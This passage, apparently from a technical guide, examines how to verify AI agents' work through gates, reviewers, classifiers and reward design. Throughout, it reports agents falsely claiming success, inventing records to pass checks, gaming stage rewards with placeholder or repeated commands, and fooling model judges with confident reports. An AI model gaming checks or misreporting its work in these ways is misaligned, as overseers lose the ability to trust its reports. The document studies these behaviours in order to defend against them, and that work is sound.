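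The three-quarters figure is a share of failures, not of all runs, and it covers only two agent designs running old models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. The share was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88%, and fell to 70% on the hardest. This could be because agents are sometimes unable to tell that they have failed. An agent that fails a hard task has often met an obvious obstacle, while one that fails an easy task may have misread something without noticing.

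### Why confident closings misled model judges

Having another model read the record may not reliably catch false successes. Advani gave records from τ²-bench to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with several prompts. Each combination of model and prompt was scored on the chance that it finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination scored 0.64.

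Confident closing messages were part of the problem. When Advani compared only failed runs, every judge rated runs where the agent claimed success as less suspicious than runs where it admitted failure. That is partly reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. But it means that a judge is most likely to miss the failures that the agent doesn't report.

Removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. Removing everything the agent had written, leaving just the customer's requests and the tool results, gave 0.61. So the judges also had trouble telling from the tool results whether the agent had made the necessary changes. Giving them the full task specification did not help.

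Warning the judge may not help either. *SeekJudge* (2026), which uses a model to score agents during training, tells its judge that an agent's claim to be done does not prove that the task is complete. In Advani's study, giving Sonnet 4.5 a list of five points to verify left its score unchanged at 0.58. These judges are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, where the best score was 0.54. But this test set contained only failed runs, and the agent had admitted failure in half of them. A perfect judge would have marked every run as incomplete and scored 0.5, so the result is weak evidence of whether the judges could recognise a failure.

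### How simpler classifiers did

Advani also trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in the records. The classifiers scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data, and a larger neural network did no better. If people reviewed the 10% of τ²-bench runs that a classifier rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best model judge. Half of the runs in the classifier's top 10% would be false alarms.

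Comparing 72% with 13% exaggerates the classifier's advantage over the judge. The published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's, where even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs could have found only 22% of the false successes. The classifier was still better, but the scores of 0.83 and 0.64 show the difference more reliably.

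A classifier like this learns what false successes usually look like, but it never checks the database. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.69. Rewriting honest failure messages in a confident style changed its classification in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. The classifier would therefore make a poor gate, especially for an agent trained to pass it. It is more useful for choosing which finished jobs a person should review.

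### Keeping the agent's account from the reviewer

If an agent's confident account of its work can mislead a reviewer, the harness can withhold that account. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) built a harness that does this for long computer tasks. When the agent tries to finish, the harness starts a second model instance as the reviewer. It gives the reviewer only the user's instructions and read access to the machine, without the agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing, or the expected answer.

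The reviewer has to find the real result itself and reject evidence that appears only in a side file the agent created. In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A file in the downloads folder contained all 14, but the reviewer found only 8 in the calendar's own storage and sent the agent back. The agent can go through up to three rounds of this.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 108 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. In three, the agent never tried to finish. The table compares the reviewer's final verdicts on the other 105 with the benchmark's score.

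| Reviewer's final verdict | Correct results | Flawed results |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |

The reviewer was usually right when it rejected a result, but it passed 68 of the 76 flawed ones (89%). A gate with these error rates would barely improve the odds that accepted work is correct. These counts cover only final verdicts, so they leave out any flaws the agent fixed after an earlier rejection. The reviewer sent 28 tasks back at least once, and 6 of them ended in success. The agent completed 29 tasks with the reviewer and 25 without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

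Yang and colleagues attribute most of the wrong passes to incorrect values and reasoning, where the reviewer misreads the source in the same way as the agent. Hiding the agent's account stops the agent from persuading the reviewer, but the reviewer can still misunderstand the task in the same way.

The reviewer also passed 14 results with skipped steps, which should be easier to detect because a missing file or an unsaved change doesn't depend on interpretation. A script that counted the calendar events would not have that weakness, but someone would have to write one for each task. Yang and colleagues chose a single prompt that worked for all 108 tasks and accepted a less reliable check.

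### Putting the record out of the agent's reach

StateGate keeps the official record where the agent can't edit it, and also checks the agent's files. Huang and colleagues claim that this check makes faking "unprofitable" because fabricating files takes so much time. That may be true of a person, but a model can invent 40 expense records faster than it can read 40 receipts.

Locking the record doesn't stop an agent from passing with invented files, as the agent in the opening example does without touching the record. Where no tool log can show whether the work was done, the gate must also compare the files with their source. For the expense claims, a separate program could read the amounts from typed receipts and compare them with those in the agent's files. It would struggle with photographs of crumpled receipts, where an agent is also most likely to guess.

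The agent shouldn't be able to alter the tests or see the answers either. *Maco-RL* removed the solutions that its models had found and protected the test files from tampering. This removed only the known leaks, however, and a cache or an old version of a project can easily go unnoticed.

### Damaging the output on purpose

StateGate deliberately damages simulated files, which will reveal a gate that accepts everything, but Huang and colleagues don't say how many such gates they found.

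A gate can pass this test and still accept placeholders. If the developer deletes C12's record, a count check will catch the deletion because only 39 records remain, but the same check would accept 40 records that all contain "$50". Developers should therefore test the gate with the shortcuts that agents take, such as invented amounts, one record copied 40 times, or a required section that says the work is planned for later. A list of shortcuts is never complete, so developers should add new ones as they find them in real runs.

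A developer can also repair the damaged record and check that the gate now accepts it. If the gate still rejects the record, something other than the damage caused the rejection. Smyth and colleagues did a similar check before running OverclaimBench. They gave a model the files containing each planted defect and confirmed that it reported the defect, then removed the defect and confirmed that the model no longer reported it.

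### Random checks by people

A person can also compare a few randomly chosen claims with their original receipts. If the agent invented 15 of the 40 records, a sample of 5 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If it invented only 2, the chance falls to 24%. Random checks are therefore much better at finding widespread faking than isolated cases.

The harness should choose the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't take more care over those claims. The person should start from the receipt rather than the agent's explanation, because a confident explanation could mislead them, as it did the model judges. Adding jobs that a classifier flags would find more problems, but some of the sample should remain random to show what the classifier misses.

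Human reviewers make mistakes too. In Rahman and colleagues' study, two annotators independently decided whether each run contained a mistake. They mostly agreed, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the runs had 200 steps, so a company could check only a few this closely.

Inspection also doesn't deter an agent that won't remember it. An employee whose expenses failed an audit may be more careful next time, but an agent's next run starts with the same model. Inspection helps when the developer acts on the finding, for example by adding a missing check.

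### When passing the check earns the reward

Some developers now use checks on sub-tasks to train agents. A reward for each completed stage gives a model more to learn from than a single score for the whole job. But it also rewards any behaviour that passes the check without doing the work.

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. The model wrote a plan for each bug, and the system turned the plan into stages with conditions that should hold at the end of each. Code checked some of these conditions and a language model judged the rest. The model being trained could earn a reward for passing a stage and a larger one for fixing the bug.

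The researchers expected the model to look for ways to satisfy the judge. For instance, if a stage called for repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, the model could run the same test several times without changing anything. They added a penalty for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar behaviour, then trained the model with and without it. After 30 rounds of training, the results on a standard set of software bugs were:

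| Training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 44.0% |
| Stage rewards without the penalty | 49.4% |
| Stage rewards with the penalty | 56.0% |

Without the penalty, the model learned to run placeholder commands and to repeat commands that only read files. Repeated commands rose by 67% compared with the untrained model. The model also fixed more bugs than before training, so it had learned to do some of the work as well as how to satisfy the judge.

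Wang and colleagues saw almost no such behaviour when they used the penalty. But they counted only the behaviours the penalty covered, so the model could have found other shortcuts. The rise in bugs fixed is better evidence that the model learned to do the work, because the project's tests measure fixes separately. They also capped the stage reward at half the reward for fixing the bug. A longer training run with the penalty raised the share of bugs fixed to 64.2%.

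*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to pass the check more than to do the work. The model answered medical and scientific questions rather than acting as an agent, but its reward came from a checklist for each question, much like the conditions at a gate. A checker model decided which items each answer satisfied. The researchers then asked three stronger models to judge the same items.

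When the checker credited the model with an item it had not satisfied before, that credit counted as wrong if all three stronger models rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

A separate medical benchmark showed the same difference. The model trained with the weak checker improved at first, then lost a quarter of its gain while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong checker was still improving when training ended.

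About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only some of an item's requirements. For example, an answer could pass "States the dose and the reason for it" by giving just the dose. Splitting such an item in two should make it easier to judge. The other common errors were accepting a point that the answer only implied and accepting a related but different point. The strong checker made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

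Rewards for intermediate steps can also fail without any obvious cheating. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) gave different rewards to different kinds of tool call, which lowered success on τ²-bench to 54%, from 68% with a reward only at the end. A call that only read data could earn more than one that changed something. The researchers then set each reward according to how strongly that kind of call correlated with success. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained with one method to play text games succeeded 41% of the time with a reward only at the end, 29% with a reward about every three steps, and 58% with one at almost every step. With another training method, both kinds of frequent reward helped equally.

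### Making the reward harder to game

One remedy is to reward only new progress. In *SWE-MILE* (2026), an agent gets credit the first time it opens a relevant file but nothing for opening it again, and it loses credit if it breaks working code just to repair it. The researchers say this naturally prevents reward hacking. It does stop an agent from collecting the same reward twice, but an agent could still open every relevant file once without understanding any of them.

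*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) also rewards net progress, on web tasks, and measures it from the website's own records. The agent can't see those records or the conditions it has to meet. The reward doesn't depend on anything the agent says about its work, so a false report can't increase it.

*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) takes another approach, making intermediate rewards depend on achieving the long-term goal. An agent then earns nothing for passing early checks if it fails the job. But an agent that can reach the goal while faking a stage still gets the reward for that stage, which is the main risk with steps like obtaining consent.

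*HIPIF* (2026) uses only penalties for individual steps, and only when the environment clearly shows that a step was wrong. The agent has no stage rewards to collect, but it also gets no penalty for skipping a step if the environment doesn't react.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that every addition can create a new weakness. Rewarding an agent for following the listed sub-tasks can also discourage good alternatives. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that web agents sometimes succeeded by a valid route that bypassed some of the sub-goals.

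A developer who trains an agent against its own gates should therefore keep some checks out of the training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the problem by scoring each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge not used in training, then counting the checklist items that only the training judge accepts. If that number rises, the model is probably learning the training judge's preferences. The method also leaves out some checklist items at random during training to make the list harder to exploit.

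### What no gate can check

As with the policy gate, code can't tell whether an agent thought about a case. A developer can ask for signs of thought, such as two alternative explanations and a reason for rejecting each, but an agent can produce these after it has settled on an answer.

Adding more requirements can even make the work worse. With the strong checker, Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model satisfied more of the checklist than the original model, but judges who compared the answers without the checklist preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most checklist items rewarded an answer for including something, and few penalised it for adding something wrong or unnecessary.

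*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by grouping checklist items that an answer must satisfy together, so a high score on some can't make up for failing others. This should help if the checklist includes accuracy and relevance, but it can't help with a quality that nobody has managed to include.

For the expense claims, someone who knows the policy could judge ten of the 240 comparisons without seeing the agent's verdicts, then compare the two sets. Repeated disagreement on the difficult claims would reveal a problem that the policy gate had missed, even if every verdict had the required quotation. Agreement wouldn't prove that the agent had considered each claim carefully.

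## What does gating cost, and when is it worth using?

Every time a gate runs, it adds to the bill for model calls, makes the job take longer, and uses staff time. It also gives the agent work that serves the gate instead of the task. This happens even on jobs where the agent would have done every step anyway.

### Where the money and time go

Running a check is usually cheap. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a reviewer on τ²-bench's simulated shop, where agents handle orders, returns and refunds. After the agent finished, the reviewer, a separate call to the same model, read up to the last eight messages and accepted or rejected the result. This cost less than a cent per job. The reviewer rejected 61% of the failed jobs, but also 17% of the correct ones.

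Redoing rejected work costs more. Suppose an agent gets a stage right 95% of the time, and a gate with those error rates makes it redo the stage until the work passes. Each stage would then take 1.24 attempts on average, and about 84% of rejections would be of correct work.

Adding a planner and a reviewer can more than double the price of a job. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) reports that such a harness cost $6.54 per question on a drug-discovery benchmark, compared with $2.80 for a published GPT-5.5 result. The harness earned full credit on 61% of questions and the published system on 52%. But the planner and reviewer ran on a different model, Opus 4.8, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

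Higher spending doesn't guarantee more finished work. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran seven harnesses on the same tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, one harness cost 2.97 times as much as another and completed fewer tasks in full. Some structure saves money. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents keep a running plan but didn't enforce it. For stronger models, the plan lowered cost, mainly by cutting repeated checks after an edit, and barely changed accuracy. For weaker models, it raised both success and cost.

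Gates also slow a job down. StateGate's audit took 66.5 minutes, compared with 34.7 for a single long prompt. The delay can be worse when sub-tasks could have run in parallel. Suppose 40 agents each handle one expense claim. Extraction and the policy check each take two minutes for most claims, but ten for one slow claim. If all 40 claims must pass extraction before any policy check starts, the two stages take 20 minutes. If each claim has its own gate, they take 12, as long as a different claim is slow in each stage.

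Human approvals add up quickly. If a manager spends three minutes on each of four gates for twenty jobs a day, approvals take four hours a day. Approving only the stage that sends emails would take one hour. The agent also has to wait until the manager is free, possibly overnight.

Someone also has to maintain the checks. If the company adds a seventh rule to its expenses policy and nobody updates the gate, the gate will keep accepting 240 verdicts even though the job now needs 280.

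Finally, an agent can focus on the procedure and neglect the task, as Opus 4.6 did with Greenblatt's thorough checklist. Extra steps can also lead an agent to make things up. Wang and colleagues gave an agent more and more steps for analysing a chart. The rate of made-up answers rose from 20% to nearly 90% when the steps did not track the evidence in the chart, but was kept near 35% when they did.

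### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic gives an unusually detailed account of these costs in a 2026 engineering post on building whole applications without human help. The post describes single runs of Anthropic's own models, judged by its own engineer, whom InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) names as Prithvi Rajasekaran.

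The harness has three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The planner leaves out most technical details, because a mistake in them would carry into everything built later. A generator then builds one feature at a time in stages called sprints. An evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser, as a user would, and scores it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below a set threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults.

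The agents write the check for each sprint just before the work begins. The generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, the evaluator objects to anything too weak or off target, and they exchange files until they agree. They agreed on 27 criteria for one sprint on a level editor.

Rajasekaran gave the same request, for a program that makes retro video games, to this harness and to a single agent. A later, simplified harness built a music program. Nextpoint's summary of the post gives these figures:

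| | Single agent | Full harness | Simplified harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| Product | Game maker | Game maker | Music program |
| Evaluator's checks | None | After every sprint | After the build |
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Cost | $9 | $200 | $124.70 |

The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, though with rough physics and a wall too high to jump. The harness's result was much better, but not all of the extra $191 paid for checking. Some of it paid for building a much larger product, because the planner had turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints. For the same $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result. In their talk *How to Build Agents That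 Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), both of Anthropic, call the full harness an expensive experiment and don't recommend it as a default.

The evaluator also took work to set up. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the sprint. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times. Even then it missed bugs in features buried deep in the program.

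Because the harness was slow and expensive, Rajasekaran tried to simplify it. The first attempt removed too much at once. Quality dropped and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. The release of Opus 4.6 during this work was another reason to simplify. Rajasekaran removed the sprints first, because the new model could build for over two hours without them, and then moved the evaluator to the end of the build, where it could still send work back to the generator. Rajasekaran kept the planner, because without it the generator built a program with fewer features. According to the post, the fresh-context restarts that Sonnet 4.5 needed had already been dropped with Opus 4.5, but Prabaker's talk dates that change to Opus 4.6.

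The generator still skipped work. On its first pass over the music program, the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, though the specification called for both. On its second pass, it found that the recording button switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator caught these gaps without checking each sprint. The lower price doesn't measure what Rajasekaran saved by removing the sprints, since the product and the model had also changed.

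Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth paying for when the model can't do the job reliably alone. With Opus 4.6, some work that had needed the evaluator no longer did. Anthropic has since released several newer models, so even less work probably needs one now.

### Sending the agent back once

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested final checks more systematically in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. They ran seven models three times on each of 31 Terminal-Bench jobs and a similar number from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs from real software projects. The models were Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5.

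Their "completion gates" are weaker than the gates described so far. When the agent stops, the harness sends it one message and then accepts whatever it submits next, without examining the work. In some versions, the harness tells the agent that an automated check found the task incomplete, even though no check was run.

The table shows the average change in the percentage of tasks solved, with the lowest and highest change for any one model in brackets. Without a gate, the models solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

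| What the harness does when the agent stops | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Asks it to reread its changes (automated notice) | +0.7 (−8.3 to +10.7) | +0.5 (−9.2 to +9.2) |
| Asks it to run its work (automated notice) | +2.6 (−10.7 to +12.0) | −0.5 (−5.7 to +4.6) |
| Asks it to run its work (system message) | +4.5 (−2.4 to +10.7) | +1.5 (−6.9 to +8.0) |
| Asks it to run its work (user message) | +4.1 (−4.8 to +15.5) | −0.3 (−6.9 to +9.2) |
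| The same, but no later than 80% of the time limit | +4.8 (−7.1 to +13.3) | +4.1 (−4.6 to +10.3) |
| Says the task is incomplete (automated notice) | +4.0 (−2.4 to +10.7) | +5.3 (−2.3 to +12.6) |
| Says the task is incomplete (user message) | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.5) | +4.1 (0.0 to +13.8) |
| The same, but no later than 80% of the time limit | +6.0 (0.0 to +17.9) | +6.2 (+1.1 to +11.5) |

Each model's figure comes from fewer than 100 attempts per benchmark, so a change of a few points may be due to chance. Some patterns are still fairly consistent. Both Qwen models and DeepSeek V4-Pro improved with all eight gates on Terminal-Bench, while Kimi did worse with six of them. MiniMax improved with all eight on SWE-bench.

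Claiming that the task was incomplete raised the cost to 1.60 to 1.76 times the baseline on Terminal-Bench and 1.48 to 1.56 times on SWE-bench, because even agents that had finished had to keep working. The extra work could also spoil a correct result. For example, Kimi had set up a server that was supposed to publish certain text. When asked to check its work, it published test content and left it there, so it failed a task that it had solved without the gate.

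A separate reviewer worked better and cost less. It ran on the inexpensive Qwen3.7-Plus, tested the finished work itself, and returned it to the agent only if it found a fault. Four versions of this reviewer raised success by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench, at no more than 1.25 times the baseline cost. In one task, an agent had translated an old program into Python and tested it on valid and invalid transactions. The reviewer tried a payment larger than the account balance and found that the new program wrote a minus sign that the original left out. The agent fixed the error and passed.

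Zhang, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to have an agent recheck its own work at the end. Their results support this advice on grounds of cost, but the study didn't include checks made by code, so it provides little evidence about them. The study also counted solved tasks rather than skipped steps, so its results don't show how many skipped steps any of the designs prevented.

### One check at the end or one after every sub-task?

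No set-up in the study had a gate after every sub-task. The closest ones reminded the agent up to four times, while it worked, to test recent changes. These reminders raised success by 3.5 to 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench, about as much as most of the completion gates, and cost between 0.90 and 1.12 times the baseline. On SWE-bench, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +3.6 points. Early prompting can therefore add little cost, but because the agent could ignore the reminders, these results don't show what early enforcement would achieve.

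Repeating the review at the end helped little after the second round. Agents solved 62.7% of the Terminal-Bench jobs with one round, 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four, while the cost per attempt rose from $0.47 to $0.61 and then $0.77. But each extra round reviews the same work, whereas a gate after each sub-task checks new work, so the benefit of adding gates may not fall off in the same way.

Checking early helps mainly because less work depends on the mistake. Suppose a job has ten equally expensive stages, each relying on the one before, and the agent gets each stage wrong 5% of the time. If a perfect check at the end sends the agent back to its first mistake, the agent repeats 2.4 stages on average. With a perfect check after every stage, it repeats only half a stage. The nine extra checks save money if each costs less than about a fifth of a stage. If the agent gets only 1% of stages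 wrong, each check has to cost less than a twentieth of a stage. Code that counts records is nearly always that cheap, but a reviewer that operates an application for several minutes may not be.

If the stages don't depend on one another, this saving disappears, and a final check that lists the missing items works as well as gating. But if a stage does something irreversible, the check has to come before it, regardless of the overhead. Zhang, Xu and Chen point out that a final reviewer in the simulated shop can reject a job after the agent has paid the wrong refund.

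### A better agent can make a gate a bad bargain

In that shop, 137 of 229 jobs failed. The reviewer stopped 83 of the failures and held back 16 correct results, or roughly five useful rejections for each mistaken one. If a better agent failed only 5% of the time and the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, the reviewer would stop about 3 failures and hold back about 16 correct results in every 100 jobs. The gate would then be worth keeping only if accepting a bad result did over five times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

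Zhang, Xu and Chen propose a formula for the value of adding a component to a harness:

net value = *V* × (gain in success) + *L* × (reduction in false passes) − (extra running cost)

*V* is the value of a correct result and *L* is the loss from accepting a bad one. The formula counts a correct result as a success even if the reviewer rejects it, so a reviewer that rejected everything would seem to cost only its fee. A company using the formula should also subtract the cost of each false rejection, including the time someone spends resolving it.

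### Choosing among five options

The table lists the conditions that favour each option.

| Option | Cost of a missed step | Can someone undo it? | Evidence to check | Procedure | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | Low | Yes | Little or none | Different for each job | Rarely skips steps in this kind of work |
| One final check | Moderate | Yes, cheaply | In the finished work or the logs | Route varies, requirements don't | Usually finishes, but leaves gaps |
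| A few guided opening steps | Low to moderate | Yes | Good at the start, poor later | Only the start is predictable | Strong once it has started well |
| Gates after every sub-task | High | Only by redoing much of the job | After every sub-task | Stable and well understood | Often skips steps or stops early |
| Preconditions on dangerous actions | Very high for a few actions | No | A record of the step that must come first | Order can vary | Any |

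It is reasonable to use no gate for a first draft that a person will read closely anyway. It is also reasonable when the only possible gate is the agent's own statement, which adds work but no evidence.

A single check at the end is a good default for long jobs that someone can correct afterwards. It leaves the agent free to choose how to do the work, and it can catch most omissions that leave evidence. In the simulated shop, adding only the final reviewer prevented almost as many false passes as adding both the reviewer and a written plan, at a twelfth of the extra cost.

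Guided opening steps suit a strong model that would otherwise start in the wrong direction, as in the scheduler job that an agent finished when given three steps but not when given ten. The steps have to contain real information about the job. Zhang, Xu and Chen gave agents either a plan written for the task or shuffled policy text with the same number of words. The real plans raised success by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4), mostly on the more complex tasks. Guided opening steps don't prevent an agent from skipping required steps later in the job.

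Gating every sub-task has the strictest requirements. The procedure must be stable enough to write down, each stage must leave evidence, and later stages must depend on earlier ones. Payroll might meet them, but research into an unfamiliar bug would not. There should also be as few stages as the agent can manage, because each boundary between stages adds risk.

A precondition is worth having whenever a single wrong action could do serious harm, because a stronger model makes such mistakes less often, but each one is just as harmful. The precondition can raise the running cost, as the identity check did in the banking trial, but the agent can still do everything else in any order.

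Companies can combine these options. For the expense claims, a company could reasonably start with a precondition on the email tool and a final script that compares the report, the records and the tool log with the list of 40 claims. If agents still leave claims unopened, the company could add a gate after extraction, since the other three stages depend on extraction. It probably doesn't need a gate between the policy check and the report.

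### What to measure in a trial

A trial should run the same jobs, with the same model and the same written procedure, with and without gates. For each set-up, the company should measure:

- **Skips per required step.** This is the number of required steps the agent left out, divided by the number that applied. Opening 40 claims counts as 40 steps, so an agent that opens 37 has skipped 7.5% of them.
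- **False passes.** These are the results with a missing or faulty step that the gate accepted, as a share of all such results. Without a gate the figure is 100%.
- **False rejections.** These are the good results that the gate sent back, as a share of all good results. Without a gate the figure is zero.
- **Task success.** A job succeeds if the final work is correct and every requirement is met.
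- **Cost.** This includes model charges, elapsed time, and staff minutes spent on approvals, false alarms and repairs to the checks.

The company can't use the gate's own verdicts to count skips, because the count would miss the gate's own mistakes. A separate script should count them from the tool log, and a person who doesn't know which setup produced the work should judge a sample of it.

A run should count as a success only if it meets every requirement, because a high average score can hide omissions. In *Harness-Bench*, 51% of runs on general tasks scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but only 26% did everything asked. Yao and colleagues describe a policy-review task in which 64 of 70 runs got the main rulings right, but 21 failed to cite an exception that applied to a missing receipt.

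In a useful third set-up, the harness would send every agent back once without checking anything. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' results show that this alone can raise success by several points. If a gate does no better than this unconditional second attempt, the comparison gives no evidence that its checks are useful.

The number of jobs needed for the comparison depends on how much the gate reduces skipping. If agents skip something in 20% of ungated jobs and 5% of gated ones, the company needs about 75 jobs in each set-up for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the gate only halves the rate to 10%, it needs about 200 in each.

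The company should repeat the trial when it changes models, removing one gate at a time as Rajasekaran did. But a trial of this size gives little evidence about rare disasters. If the agent sends no unauthorised emails in 100 jobs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, so finding none is not a good reason to remove a precondition on a dangerous action.
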